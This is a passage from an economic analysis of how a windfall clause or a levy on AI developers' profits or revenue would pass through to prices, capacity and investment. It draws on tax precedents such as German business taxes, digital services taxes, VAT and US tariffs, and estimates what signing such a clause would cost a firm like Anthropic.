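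Computing capacity seems to have been scarce lately. Anthropic would hardly have paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity otherwise. Demirer and colleagues also saw signs of limited capacity in 2025, when companies' systems tended to slow down as customers requested more tokens. But Anthropic could get more capacity by paying more, so supply was not completely fixed, and AI firms would probably still have passed some of a charge on to customers.

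The AI developer doesn't always keep the scarcity rent. A developer that leased computers years ago at a low fixed price keeps it and would bear most of the charge, but one that leases them by the month pays much of the rent to a cloud company. If every developer had to pay $1 for each unit it sold, they would all be willing to pay less for short-term capacity, and its price would fall. Cloud companies, and eventually their chip suppliers, would then bear part of the charge.

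A charge on sales might also shift computers from serving customers to training new models, which produces no sales and so would not be charged. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training, in the first quarter, about two and a half times what it spent on serving customers. If serving customers became less profitable, the company could move some machines to training, which would leave fewer tokens to sell and push up their price. The size of this shift would depend on how well the same machines could do both jobs. A shortage therefore protects customers less reliably than the 40-unit example implies, and only until enough new data centres open.

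### From the developer to the final customer

Many people use AI inside another company's product, such as an app for lawyers or a customer service system. Suppose the AI developer in the example sells its tokens to the maker of such an app, and final customers buy 120 units minus 10 for every dollar the app costs. If the app maker is also a monopolist and has no other costs, the developer charges it $7 and the app maker charges $9.50. With a $1 charge on the developer, the prices rise to $7.50 and $9.75. Each company passes on half of its own cost increase, so only 25 cents of the $1 charge reaches the final customer.

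If many app makers compete, however, they have little profit to absorb a cost increase, so customers pay the whole 50 cents. An app maker that always charges twice what it pays for tokens would raise its price by $1. This rule can be sensible, because a profit-maximizing firm would do the same if demand for its app had a constant elasticity of 2.

Tokens are also only part of what most apps cost to run. If they make up a fifth of an app maker's costs, a 5% rise in token prices raises its total costs by 1%. The maker may then leave its prices unchanged for a while, or switch some tasks to a cheaper model.

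App makers sometimes buy access to a model through an intermediary instead of directly from its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, and Demirer and colleagues found that resellers of closed models charge almost exactly what the developer does. A price rise by the developer would therefore reach customers through every channel. OpenRouter adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, so a 50-cent increase by the developer would cost its customers about 53 cents. No single developer controls the price of an open model, and at least ten companies host some of the most popular ones. Those companies would probably have to pass on most of a charge, although the large differences between their prices suggest that competition is far from perfect.

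Anthropic and OpenAI sell their services in different ways, so the same charge would show up in different places. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay per token, with less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). ChatGPT subscriptions bring in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Huxiu. A researcher looking for the effect at Anthropic should start with token prices and app makers' bills. At OpenAI, usage limits on monthly plans might be more informative.

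The amount an AI firm owes under a levy on revenue would depend on the accounting rules for resold AI. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces gross, meaning that it reports what the customer pays as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a cost. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure), a 3% levy on reported revenue takes $3, or 3.75% of the $80 that Anthropic receives. If Anthropic reported only the $80, it would owe $2.40.

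A levy can also tax the same tokens more than once. If the government took 3% of every AI company's revenue, and the app maker counted as one, the developer would owe 21 cents on its $7 sale and the app maker would owe 28.5 cents on its $9.50 sale, before either changed its price. Together they would owe 5.2% of what the final customer pays. A developer that made its own app would owe the levy only once, so the levy would favour companies that make both the model and the app. Governments could avoid this by letting each company deduct its payments to other AI companies, as businesses do under a value-added tax, or by charging only the developer, per token.

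## What happened to prices when profits and sales were taxed

Economists in the United States and Germany have found that prices at shops and fuel stations rose after governments raised taxes on company profits. This was not expected, because a firm's most profitable price stays the same when it must give away a share of its profit. Taxes on sales are expected to raise prices and usually have, but by amounts that vary a lot between markets.

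### Taxes on company profits

Governments often change taxes in response to local economic conditions, which may also affect local prices. To separate the effect of the tax, Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2019), in *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, studied products that companies make in one American state and sell in others. If Ohio raises its corporate tax, a cereal maker there pays more, but Texas shoppers' incomes and demand for cereal stay the same. If that cereal then gets more expensive in Texas, the tax is a likely cause.

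Using prices for individual barcodes, they found that when the share of profit a producer kept after tax fell by 1%, its retail prices rose by 0.27%. They calculated that customers bore 41% of the tax. Both estimates have since changed. Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020) put the price response at 0.17% and the customers' share at 31%. Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2023) put the response at 0.24% and wrote that the customers' share may be more than 40%. The price response is the more reliable estimate because the data record prices directly, while the split between customers, workers and owners also depends on a model.

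The 2023 version found no price effect for firms whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. This is mildly reassuring, because a general rise in local costs would probably have affected those firms' prices too.

Germany is a better place to study this question, because each of its more than 10,000 municipalities sets its own business tax rate. Jacob, Müller and Wulff (2020) followed more than 15,000 fuel stations for five years and compared those where the tax rose with those where it didn't. On average, each percentage point of tax added 0.1 cent to the price of fuel, but stations near a country with cheaper fuel didn't raise their prices.

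*The Asymmetric Incidence of Business Taxes* (Winter, Doerrenberg and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the fuel study, estimates that customers bore 64% of the tax burden and the stations' owners 36%. The study had no data on wages and assumed that workers bore none of the burden, because minimum wage rules left little room to cut their pay. If workers did bear some of it, both estimates are too high.

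The largest of these studies is *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices* (Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt, 2025). It covers 1,058 changes in local German tax rates between 2013 and 2017, which affected 4,754 makers of food, drinks, toiletries and similar goods. Like the study by Baker and colleagues, it includes only shops outside the producer's home region. A one-percentage-point rise in the producer's tax rate raised the retail prices of its products by about 0.3% within a year, and prices stayed higher afterwards.

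The researchers checked this result in several ways. Prices didn't start to rise before the tax did. When the researchers gave each municipality a tax change from a randomly chosen neighbour, the effect disappeared. The original effect shrank to 0.2% when they compared only products of the same broad type in the same region, and to 0.27% when they left out firms with known branches elsewhere. They located each producer by its registered address, which is a weakness because a firm with factories in several towns pays tax in all of them.

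The typical tax change was only about 0.6 points, so the typical price change was under 0.2%, or less than half a cent on a €2 bottle of shampoo. Even so, this is more than the tax seems to justify. Suppose a drinks company has sales of €100 million and €100 million of shareholders' money, which must earn 8% after tax. If its total tax rate is 30%, it must make €11.43 million before tax. When the rate rises to 31%, its tax bill on that profit rises by about €114,000, and it needs another €166,000 of pre-tax profit to leave shareholders with the same €8 million. But a 0.3% price increase would bring in €300,000, assuming no customers left and ignoring the shops' share.

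The fuel result raises the same doubt. One more percentage point of tax would cost a station 0.1 cent per litre only if it made a taxable profit of 10 cents per litre, which is probably more than most stations make. So perhaps these companies had been charging less than they could, or the tax raised their costs in ways that the example leaves out, or the estimates are somewhat too high.

When asked directly, managers give a similar but milder answer. Winter and colleagues asked German firms how they would pay for a permanently higher tax on profit. Of every €100 of extra tax, the firms expected to find:

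- €24 by paying less to owners;
- €18 by raising prices;
- €17 by cutting pay or jobs;
- €15 by investing less;
- €13 from reserves.

The rest came from tax planning and other sources. About 46% of the firms wouldn't raise prices at all. That is a much smaller share than in the surveys Goode described in 1946, in which a large majority of businessmen with an opinion said they couldn't pass such a tax on.

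The survey had 6,749 usable responses, but only 2.5% of the firms invited took part, and half of those had five employees or fewer. The firms also reported what they expected to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. Larger firms expected to raise about 8 percentage points less of the money through prices than the smallest firms did, and a company with windfall profits would be far larger than any firm in the survey.

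Winter and colleagues also found that firms would respond less to a tax cut than to a tax increase, using only €2 of every €100 they saved to lower prices. A signatory whose profit moved in and out of the 20% bracket might behave similarly, raising prices when large payments began and leaving them there when the payments shrank. This asymmetry would matter only if the payments raised prices in the first place.

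### Why those prices rose

The argument that a payment on profit leaves prices alone assumes that the payment doesn't affect the firm's costs. An ordinary corporate tax does affect them, because a company can deduct wages and materials but not the return that its shareholders need. Dedola and colleagues build this into a model of a producer with market power. For a given markup, its price is proportional to

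C / (1 − τ)<sup>k</sup>,

where C is its marginal cost, τ is the tax rate and k is the share of its costs that it can't deduct. If the company can deduct everything, k is zero and the tax drops out. If k is 0.3, one more point of tax raises the price by about 0.3%.

The American results fit this explanation. The 2020 version of the study by Baker and colleagues found weaker price effects for companies with a lot of debt. American companies can generally deduct interest, so a company that borrows more has a smaller k.

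This explanation also applies to a windfall clause, because O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit before subtracting the return that shareholders need. A signatory in the 20% bracket would owe 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit from a new data centre, including the return that investors required before they would fund it.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over, however. A signatory with a marginal obligation of 20% keeps a fifth less of its next dollar. If its prices responded as the grocery producers' did, they would rise by roughly 4% to 7%. For the signatory in the earlier example, which makes $5 trillion on revenue of $25 trillion and owes $488 billion, a 4% price rise would bring in $1 trillion if its customers stayed. That is about twice the payment, so it seems a mistake to apply estimates based on half-point tax changes to an obligation this large.

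A better estimate uses a k calculated for the signatory itself. The firm in the example has $20 trillion of deductible costs. If its shareholders have invested $10 trillion and require 10% a year, their return adds $1 trillion, so k is about 0.05 and the formula gives a price rise of about 1%. With half as much shareholder investment, the rise would be about 0.5%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a firm whose profits are mostly economic rent should raise prices less in response than a detergent maker that earns little more than its investors require. The increase would also take years to appear, because it comes from the firm building less capacity.

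Other explanations for the German and American results are less relevant to a windfall clause. A fuel station that barely covers its costs has to raise its price or close when its tax goes up, and if some stations close, the rest can charge more. No firm with a profit above 1% of gross world product would be in that position. Small businesses may also set prices to reach a target income after tax, which large companies are less likely to do.

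A local tax also gives a company a reason to invest elsewhere. A clause that counts worldwide profit doesn't, because a signatory can't avoid it by moving its data centres abroad. Investors can still move their money from the signatory to another firm.

In most of the German municipalities that Dedola and colleagues studied, only one producer in the data paid the higher tax, much as a lone signatory would pay while its rivals didn't. Prices rose despite competition from those rivals, and they rose most where the product was already popular. In regions and shops where a product's market share was in the top tenth, a one-point tax rise increased its price by over 0.3 percentage points more than where its share was in the bottom tenth. The producer's total size made little difference. The leading AI developers have large market shares, so if their costs did rise, they might be able to pass on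 more than a small rival could.

### Windfall taxes on oil, gas and banks

The United States had a "windfall profit tax" on crude oil from 1980 to 1988. Despite its name, it was an excise tax on the difference between the market price of oil and a base price, as Lazzari (1990) explains in *Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Oil*. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* gives the rate for integrated oil companies, which both produce and refine oil, as 70% of that difference.

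Suppose the base price is $15 and the market price is $30. An integrated company owes $10.50 in tax on each barrel and keeps $19.50, whether the barrel costs $5 or $25 to produce. If a barrel costs $21 to produce, the company would make $9 without the tax but loses $1.50 with it, so it leaves the oil in the ground. A true tax on profit would take only part of the $9, so the barrel would still be worth producing.

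Congress meant the crude oil windfall profit tax to capture some of the extra revenue producers would get when oil price controls ended, without reducing production. The US Internal Revenue Service recorded almost $78 billion of the tax through the end of 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, the tax may have cut domestic oil production by between 1.2% and 8% over its lifetime. By 1987 and 1988, oil prices were so low that the tax raised little or no revenue, but companies and the government still had to do the paperwork.

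Even so, American drivers probably didn't pay much of the tax. If domestic producers had asked for more, refiners would have bought imported crude at the world price instead. The Congressional Research Service likewise predicted in *CRS Examines Oil Industry, Windfall Profit Tax* that neither a new excise nor a new tax on oil companies' income would raise the price of crude, so neither was likely to raise prices at the pump. That prediction rests on how the oil market works, not on measurements from the 1980s.

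A tax on sales can leave prices unchanged if customers have a good untaxed alternative, as oil refiners did. But natural gas imports were small and expensive at the time, so domestic gas producers could have passed on some of a similar tax before pipelines had reason to switch to them.

European governments introduced new windfall taxes after energy prices soared in 2022, some of them on profits. The European Union required its members to take at least 33% of the profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies above 120% of their 2018 to 2021 average, or to adopt an equivalent measure. At the minimum rate, a company that had averaged €10 billion and then made €30 billion would owe 33% of the €18 billion above its €12 billion threshold, or about €5.9 billion. Like the windfall clause, this contribution took a fixed share of excess profits only, so the company still gained from every extra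 euro.

The EU adopted the contribution in October 2022, however, and countries could apply it to profits from that same year, so it couldn't affect prices companies had already charged. It might make them expect something similar next time, but that expectation would affect investment more than current prices.

The United Kingdom added a levy on profits from domestic oil and gas production, at 25% from May 2022 and 35% from January 2023. The levy did not exempt ordinary profit. North Sea oil sells at prices set in much larger markets, so British producers had little chance of passing the levy on to buyers.

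Spain's levies were closer to a sales tax. Large energy companies had to pay 1.2% of their revenue, and large banks had to pay 4.8% of their income from interest and fees, after subtracting the interest and fees they paid out. Suppose a bank earns €4 in interest on a €100 loan, pays depositors €1, and has €2 of staff costs and loan losses, leaving a profit of €1. The levy is 4.8% of €3, or about 14 cents, which is a seventh of the profit. Even a loan that only breaks even would add to the levy, so the bank has a reason to charge more for it or turn the borrower away.

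Spain's law forbade companies to pass the levy on to customers. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to know what a bank would have charged without the levy. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which gave banks an obvious reason to raise their loan rates.

Good evidence on how these European levies affected prices seems scarce. Wholesale gas prices rose and fell so much in 2022 and 2023 that a change of 1% or 2% would have been almost impossible to notice. The companies that paid the levies were also the ones most affected by the crisis, so researchers have few similar companies to compare them with.

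### Taxes on digital revenue

Several European countries have taxed the revenue of large digital companies, and these taxes are the closest precedent for a government levy on AI revenue. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax on search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020. Both taxes apply only to very large companies, on their revenue from local users. Companies owe the tax even if they make no profit, although the British tax has some relief for businesses with low margins.

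The companies were unusually open about their responses. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. Google added a surcharge of 2% to bills for advertisements shown in the United Kingdom and 5% for those shown in Austria, where the tax rate was 5%. Apple did not change its App Store prices in Britain, France and Italy, but it took the tax into account when calculating its payments to app developers.

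If customers don't react, these surcharges pass nearly all of the tax on to them. For every £100 that Google used to collect, it now bills £102, pays 2% of that in tax, and keeps £99.96.

In theory, the increase should have been smaller, because a tax on revenue hardly changes the most profitable price for a firm like Google, which can show one more advertisement at very little cost. Either the companies' marginal costs were higher than they seem, or they had been charging less than the most profitable price. The second explanation is plausible for a company that worries about its reputation with regulators and small businesses. A new tax gives such a company an excuse to raise its fees, and it can shift the blame to the government by listing the tax on the invoice.

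A company that adds a surcharge may still bear the tax. Google sells most search advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay £1 for a click, including all fees, would bid £1 before a 2% surcharge and about 98p after it. If all advertisers did this, they would pay the same total as before and Google would bear the tax. In practice, some wouldn't adjust their bids, perhaps because they never noticed the surcharge.

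The effect on shoppers would also be hard to see. If Amazon's fee on a £20 item is 15%, or £3, a 2% increase in the fee adds 6p. A seller who passed all of it on would charge £20.06, but many sellers would keep the price at £20 and absorb the 6p, at least for a while.

In a 2019 report for the technology industry, the French tax firm Taj forecast that consumers would bear about 55% of the French tax, businesses that use the platforms about 40%, and the large digital companies only about 5%. The industry had an obvious interest in that result, and the forecast came from a model, not from prices after the tax began. Testing it would require comparing the prices that advertisers and shoppers actually paid with prices in similar countries that had no such tax.

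The surcharges are good evidence that AI companies will try to pass on a levy on revenue, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. Passing it on may be easier for AI developers than for Google. Most sell tokens and subscriptions at posted prices, so a customer can't respond to a surcharge by bidding less. They also spend much more on each sale, which gives them an ordinary reason to raise prices. But a customer who refuses to pay more for tokens can often try another model.

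### Value-added tax and fuel

Value-added tax (VAT) falls on nearly everything shoppers buy, so researchers have far more evidence about it. In *Why VAT Pass-Through Varies Across Countries*, Bernardino, Brinca and colleagues (2025) used monthly prices for up to 50 types of product in 16 European countries between 1999 and 2019. They split the markets into two groups by concentration, meaning the share of revenue that went to a few large firms.

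In the less concentrated markets, shoppers paid about 50% of a VAT change in the month it took effect. In the more concentrated ones, they paid about 10%, which was barely distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that a firm needs a large margin to absorb part of a cost increase.

However, these figures are for a single month. In the less concentrated markets, prices also moved by about 30% of the tax change three months before it took effect, apparently because governments announce January changes well in advance, so the total there may have been closer to 80%. The researchers didn't try to estimate the full effect over time, so firms in concentrated markets might just have been slower to adjust their prices.

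Their estimates for individual countries are also noisy. Estimated pass-through was 107% in Italy and minus 62% in France, which would mean that French prices fell when the tax rose. The French figure is implausible, and its margin of error includes zero. Governments don't choose VAT changes at random, either. The researchers compared products within the same country and month, which removes the effect of a recession but not of anything that affected only the product whose tax changed.

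Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI firms would absorb most of a levy on sales, but the concentration figures behind that inference aren't really comparable. On a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000, Du's figure for the market in running language models was 2,086, while Slovenia, the most concentrated country in Bernardino and colleagues' data, averages about 1,020. Bernardino and colleagues had to measure concentration for very broad industries, in which no single firm could have a large share. A local market for one product may be much more concentrated than its industry appears.

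Their results also seem to conflict with those of Dedola and colleagues, who found larger price increases for products with large market shares. The difference between the taxes may explain this. A VAT change affects every seller, and those with large margins can choose to absorb it. A local business tax affects one producer, which can't raise its price much if its market share is small, because shoppers will buy a rival's product. If this explanation is right, the VAT results are more useful for predicting the effect of a levy on the whole AI industry, and the local tax results for a payment by one large firm.

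Fuel makes a cleaner comparison because researchers have studied several kinds of tax in the same business. Stolper (2024), in *Income and Energy Tax Pass-through*, found that when Spanish regions raised their diesel taxes between 2010 and 2013, stations passed on about 91% of the increase, and somewhat more in richer municipalities. In Greece, according to research that Bernardino and colleagues cite, pass-through for petrol was 50% in monopolistic markets and 80% in competitive ones. The simplest model, with a straight demand curve, also gives 50% for one seller and 80% for four.

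Tax cuts reach drivers too, though not completely. Germany lowered its VAT for six months in 2020 to help the economy through the pandemic. *Are temporary value-added tax reductions passed on to consumers* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Schnitzer, 2020) compared every price change at German fuel stations that June and July with those in France. German prices fell quickly, but for every type of fuel they fell by less than the tax cut. The study covered only the first month of the cut, and a firm may treat a six-month change differently from a permanent one.

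Stations in different countries therefore passed on between half and nearly all of a tax on fuel sales. This supports the guess that AI developers would pass on 70% or more of an industry-wide charge, although fuel sellers can pass on a tax easily. Every station sells almost the same product, and its main cost is wholesale fuel, whose price drivers see in the news. Stations also change their prices far more often than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

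### The American tariffs

Tariffs show how a charge spreads through other companies before it reaches the final customer. In 2025 the United States raised its average tariff rate from about 3% in January to a peak of about 16% in September. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) found that American importers bore about 90% of the increase at the border, while foreign sellers absorbed the rest by cutting their prices.

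A 10% tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods by an estimated 2.6%. The rise is smaller than the tariff because many of the goods in American shops are made in the US, and the price of an imported good also includes American transport, rent and wages. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that shops would absorb three-quarters of the tariff.

| How the tariff raises prices | Effect of a 10% tariff on consumer goods prices |
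|---|---|
| Imported goods cost more | 1.7% |
| American producers pay more for imported parts and materials | 0.8% |
| American producers charge more because imports compete less | 0.2% |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The first effect was almost immediate, but the other two took nine to twelve months to build up. Under a levy on AI usage, the price of tokens might similarly change at once, and the price of legal advice or software written with AI perhaps a year later. These estimates compare more exposed goods with less exposed ones, so they leave out any effect the tariffs had on all prices together, for example through the exchange rate.

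A tax can also cost customers more than the government collects. Flaaen and colleagues studied an earlier American tariff on European wine, in force from 2019 to 2021, and found that wine buyers paid an extra $1.59 a bottle while the government collected $1.19. Foreign producers bore part of the tariff, but the wine then passed through an importer, a distributor and a shop. Companies along the way added a percentage markup to a cost that now included the tariff.

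Wine buyers paid about $1.34 for each dollar of tax. An app maker that always charges twice what it pays for tokens would raise its price by $2 for each $1 increase in its token costs. However, the wine came from a single large importer, and American alcohol rules require more middlemen than most products have. A customer who buys tokens directly from the developer wouldn't pay these extra markups.

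### Which precedents are most like a windfall clause

The taxes below are ranked roughly by how closely they resemble a windfall-clause payment. The most important similarity is whether the charge depends on profit or on sales, because that determines whether an extra sale costs the firm more. The next most important are whether the charge spares ordinary profits and whether the firm's rivals also have to pay it.

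| Rank | Precedent | What the payment depends on | Who pays | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU contribution of 2022 | Profit above a recent average | Fossil fuel companies across the EU | No good estimate |
| 2 | UK energy levy | Profit from oil and gas production | All UK producers | Probably close to none |
| 3 | German local business tax | Nearly all profit | Often one producer in a town | Groceries up 0.3% and fuel up 0.1 cent per point of tax |
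| 4 | US state corporate taxes | Nearly all profit | Companies taxable in the state | Up 0.17% to 0.27% when after-tax share falls 1% |
| 5 | US oil tax of 1980 | Price of each barrel above a base | US oil producers | Probably close to none |
| 6 | Digital services taxes | Revenue | A few very large companies | Surcharges of about the full tax |
| 7 | VAT, fuel taxes and tariffs | Sales or imports | Nearly every seller or importer | From almost none to more than the full tax |

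The two closest precedents have the weakest evidence on prices. The German business tax is probably the most useful precedent, because researchers have measured its effects well and it often affects one firm but not its rivals. Its main drawback is that it taxes the normal return of ordinary companies, so it should raise prices more than a payment that falls mostly on economic rent.

None of the seven was a voluntary promise. A company that signs a windfall clause to win goodwill might hesitate to add a surcharge like Google's, because customers could reasonably object to covering a payment the company chose to make.

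The order would also change if the contract measured something other than profit. If the clause were based on AI revenue, digital services taxes would come first, and customers should expect to see the charge on their bills.

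## Investment, computing capacity and later prices

A windfall payment that does not change this year's prices could still raise prices several years later. If a signatory would keep less of the profit from its next data centre, it may not build it. It would then have less computing capacity to sell, or would have to offer customers a weaker model than it could otherwise have run.

### What the next data centre has to earn

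Suppose a signatory in the 20% bracket can spend $100 billion of its shareholders' money on computers that wear out after a year, and that the shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at the same risk. Without a clause, the computers have to bring in $110 billion after running costs. The signatory deducts the $100 billion and reports a profit of $10 billion. All of that is normal return, but under the clause the signatory owes a fifth of it, so shareholders get only 8%. To leave them with 10%, the project has to make a profit of $12.5 billion. Projects that would return between 10% and 12.5% are no longer worth doing. In the 50% bracket, a project would have to return 20%.

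In the market from the earlier examples, customers use 120 units a day minus 10 for every dollar of the price. Suppose each unit costs $2 to run, plus $1 for wear on the computers and $1 for the return that shareholders need on the money invested in them. The full cost is $4, so the firm builds capacity for 40 units and charges $8. With a 20% payment, the $1 return has to rise to $1.25, which brings the full cost to $4.25. The firm now builds capacity for 38.75 units and charges about $8.13, 1.6% more. With a 50% payment, it would charge $8.50.

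The price stays at $8 at first because the firm already owns enough computers for 40 units and still makes the most money by selling all 40. The price rises only as old computers wear out and the firm doesn't replace all of them. In a growing market, the firm would instead add capacity more slowly.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the price goes to the shareholders' normal return, which is an eighth in this example. For AI developers today, the fraction could be larger. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its stock market listing and a private sale of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). At a 10% return, the buyers need about $12 billion a year. Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in its best quarter of the first half of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026), and at that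 pace the buyers' return would be a quarter of its annual revenue. But revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so the fraction could be far lower by the time any windfall arrived.

Borrowing changes the calculation because O'Keefe and colleagues count profit before income tax but after interest. If the signatory borrows the $100 billion at 6%, it deducts $6 billion of interest, and a project that just covers the interest adds nothing to the payment. Leasing has the same effect because the signatory deducts all of the rent, including the part that provides a return to the computers' owner. In the 40-unit example, a firm that rented its computers at the same full cost would keep charging $8.

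AI developers already rent much of their capacity. Anthropic, with its $630 billion of computing contracts, would therefore have less reason to cut back than a developer that built all its capacity with shareholders' money. A clause would also encourage signatories to borrow and lease more, which would make them more vulnerable if demand is weaker than expected. Investors were worried about AI companies' debt even before Anthropic's listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

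### Leaving the normal return out

A clause could remove the effect by letting the signatory deduct the full cost of an investment at once, as in Brown's cash-flow tax. In the example, shareholders would put in $80 billion after the deduction and get back $88 billion after the payment, so they would earn their 10%.

This works only if the signatory has at least $100 billion of other profit in the 20% bracket to deduct the cost from. The contract would also have to stop it deducting interest. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* attaches the same condition to the equivalent tax. Otherwise a signatory that borrowed the $100 billion at 6% could deduct both the cost of the computers and the interest on the loan, and a project that returned only 4.5% would be worth doing.

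Alternatively, the contract could keep ordinary depreciation and add an allowance for the normal return. At a rate of 10%, the signatory would subtract another $10 billion. It would owe nothing on a project that made $10 billion and $1 billion on a project that made $15 billion. The rate is hard to choose. If the contract allowed only 5%, a project would still have to return 11.25% to be worthwhile. If it allowed 15%, a project returning 8.75% would look worthwhile, and the distributor would be subsidising data centres that earn too little to justify building them.

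An allowance would greatly change who pays. Suppose again that the signatory earning $5 trillion on revenue of $25 trillion has shareholders who have invested $10 trillion and need a 10% return.

- With an allowance, it subtracts $1 trillion before applying the brackets and owes $288 billion instead of $488 billion. Its prices stay the same, and shareholders keep $4.71 trillion.
- Without one, suppose it eventually builds less and its prices rise by just enough to restore the normal return, with hardly any customers leaving. That takes a 1% price increase, which brings in $250 billion a year. It then owes $538 billion, and shareholders again keep $4.71 trillion.

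The extra $250 billion that the distributor receives in the version without an allowance therefore comes entirely from customers. A 1% price rise sounds trivial, but here it funds almost half of the payment. (If the firm could pass on only half of the cost, as with a straight demand curve, customers would pay roughly half as much.)

This is hard to reconcile with an endnote in which O'Keefe and colleagues claim that the clause won't harm consumers by raising prices, because shareholders and, to a lesser degree, workers ultimately pay corporate income taxes. The claim holds for the part of the payment that falls on economic rent, but it probably fails for the part that falls on the normal return. The German and American studies of retail prices, most of which appeared later, also count against the claim.

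A distributor could raise the 20% rate to about 35% to collect the original $488 billion while still granting an allowance. In theory this would not reduce investment, but it would give the signatory a much stronger reason to inflate its costs.

### Taxing the rents from AI

Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should generally leave the normal return untaxed and tax rents heavily where they can identify them. They expect AI to make this approach more valuable, because a few firms may earn large rents from market power while labour's share of income falls. Among other measures, they suggest a windfall tax that applies once a firm's rate of return passes a threshold.

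The illustrative windfall function has a threshold for total profit instead, and the two can produce opposite results. A company that makes $1.4 trillion on $14 trillion of shareholders' money earns a 10% return, possibly with no rent, but it would owe about $36 billion in today's economy. A company that makes $100 billion on $20 billion of shareholders' money would owe nothing, even though almost all of its profit is rent. The clause's designers reasonably wanted to catch firms that were enormous relative to the world economy, but size is a poor guide to how much a firm can pay without cutting investment.

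Sometimes nobody can tell how much of a firm's profit is rent and how much is a return on capital. Korinek and Lockwood model a government that must tax ordinary capital at the same rate as a resource in fixed supply, such as land or radio spectrum, and can't tax consumption as heavily as it would like. The best tax rate in their model is higher when the fixed resource earns more of the income and when fewer people own it. By analogy, a windfall clause that takes a share of all profit is easier to justify when more of that profit is rent.

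They also list windfall clauses among private schemes based on shares and say that such schemes avoid the distortions of taxing the normal return. That seems right for a gift of shares that the firm has already made. It doesn't fit the 2020 windfall function, which charges the normal return along with everything else. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the Brookings version of Korinek and Lockwood, and Anthropic had no input into the paper.)

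They give different advice on taxing capital for a more distant future in which AI systems own most of it and spend its output on their own aims. People would then get little from taxes on wages or consumption, so the government would have to take a share of the capital itself each year. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. Even a low rate can have a large effect on computing capacity because it applies to the whole stock every year. Capital that would have grown by 20% a year grows by about 15% instead, and after ten years it is a third smaller than it would have been.

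### What signing costs in advance

O'Keefe and colleagues tried to show that signing a windfall clause would be cheap by estimating its expected present cost. They assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. They discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies. The expected cost came to $649 million, about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

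The arithmetic is slightly off. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting, but they multiplied by 0.9, which is the same as discounting at 11.1%. Over 41 years the difference adds up. The standard calculation is

0.01 × $488.12 billion × 11 ÷ 1.1<sup>41</sup> ≈ $1.08 billion,

where the 11 turns an endless series of yearly payments into a single sum in 2060. The discount rate has another problem, because a market rate of 10% includes expected inflation while the payments are in constant dollars. If inflation is 2%, the matching rate is about 7.8%, and the cost of signing rises to $3.0 billion.

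The assumed chance and date matter far more. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the date came from a survey of AI experts and that the report used it as a baseline without judging whether it was realistic. Investors have since valued AI developers very highly. Anthropic's listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion.

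The table below repeats the estimate for a company like Anthropic, assuming the windfall is as large relative to today's world economy as in the 2060 example. The company would make about $2.4 trillion a year and owe $233 billion. The discount rate is still 10%, and payments are still constant. The last column compares the value of the windfall to shareholders, after 21% tax but before any payment, with Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.

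| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Expected cost of signing | Windfall's share of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2060 | $1.0 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2036 | $9.9 billion | 5% |
| 10% | 2036 | $99 billion | 53% |
| 10% | 2031 | $159 billion | 86% |

Tax deductions would cut these costs by about a fifth. In every row, shareholders would then lose about a tenth of the part of the company's value that comes from the windfall.

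The valuation limits the chance that investors could be assigning to a windfall. If they saw more than a 19% chance of one starting in 2036, that alone would make Anthropic worth more than $1.5 trillion. But investors may not expect a windfall at all. If Anthropic's profit reached 0.1% of gross world product in 2030 and then grew by 5% a year along with the world economy, the company would be worth about $1.8 trillion and would never owe anything. The valuation is therefore consistent with a cost of signing anywhere from almost nothing to about $150 billion.

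A 3% chance of a windfall from 2036 seems reasonable, but it is only a guess. At that probability, signing would cost Anthropic about $24 billion after tax relief, or 1.6% of its value. That is no longer cheap by the standards of corporate philanthropy, but it is about a third of the $75 billion that Anthropic's proposed gift of 5% of its shares would be worth at the same valuation.

The legal argument for signing looks somewhat weaker at this price. Delaware courts require a corporate gift to be reasonable, and they have used the tax limit on charitable deductions as a guide. That limit is a percentage of taxable income, so it does little to justify an expected gift of $24 billion from a company with no taxable income. The directors would have to rely more on the goodwill they expected in return or, at Anthropic, on the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

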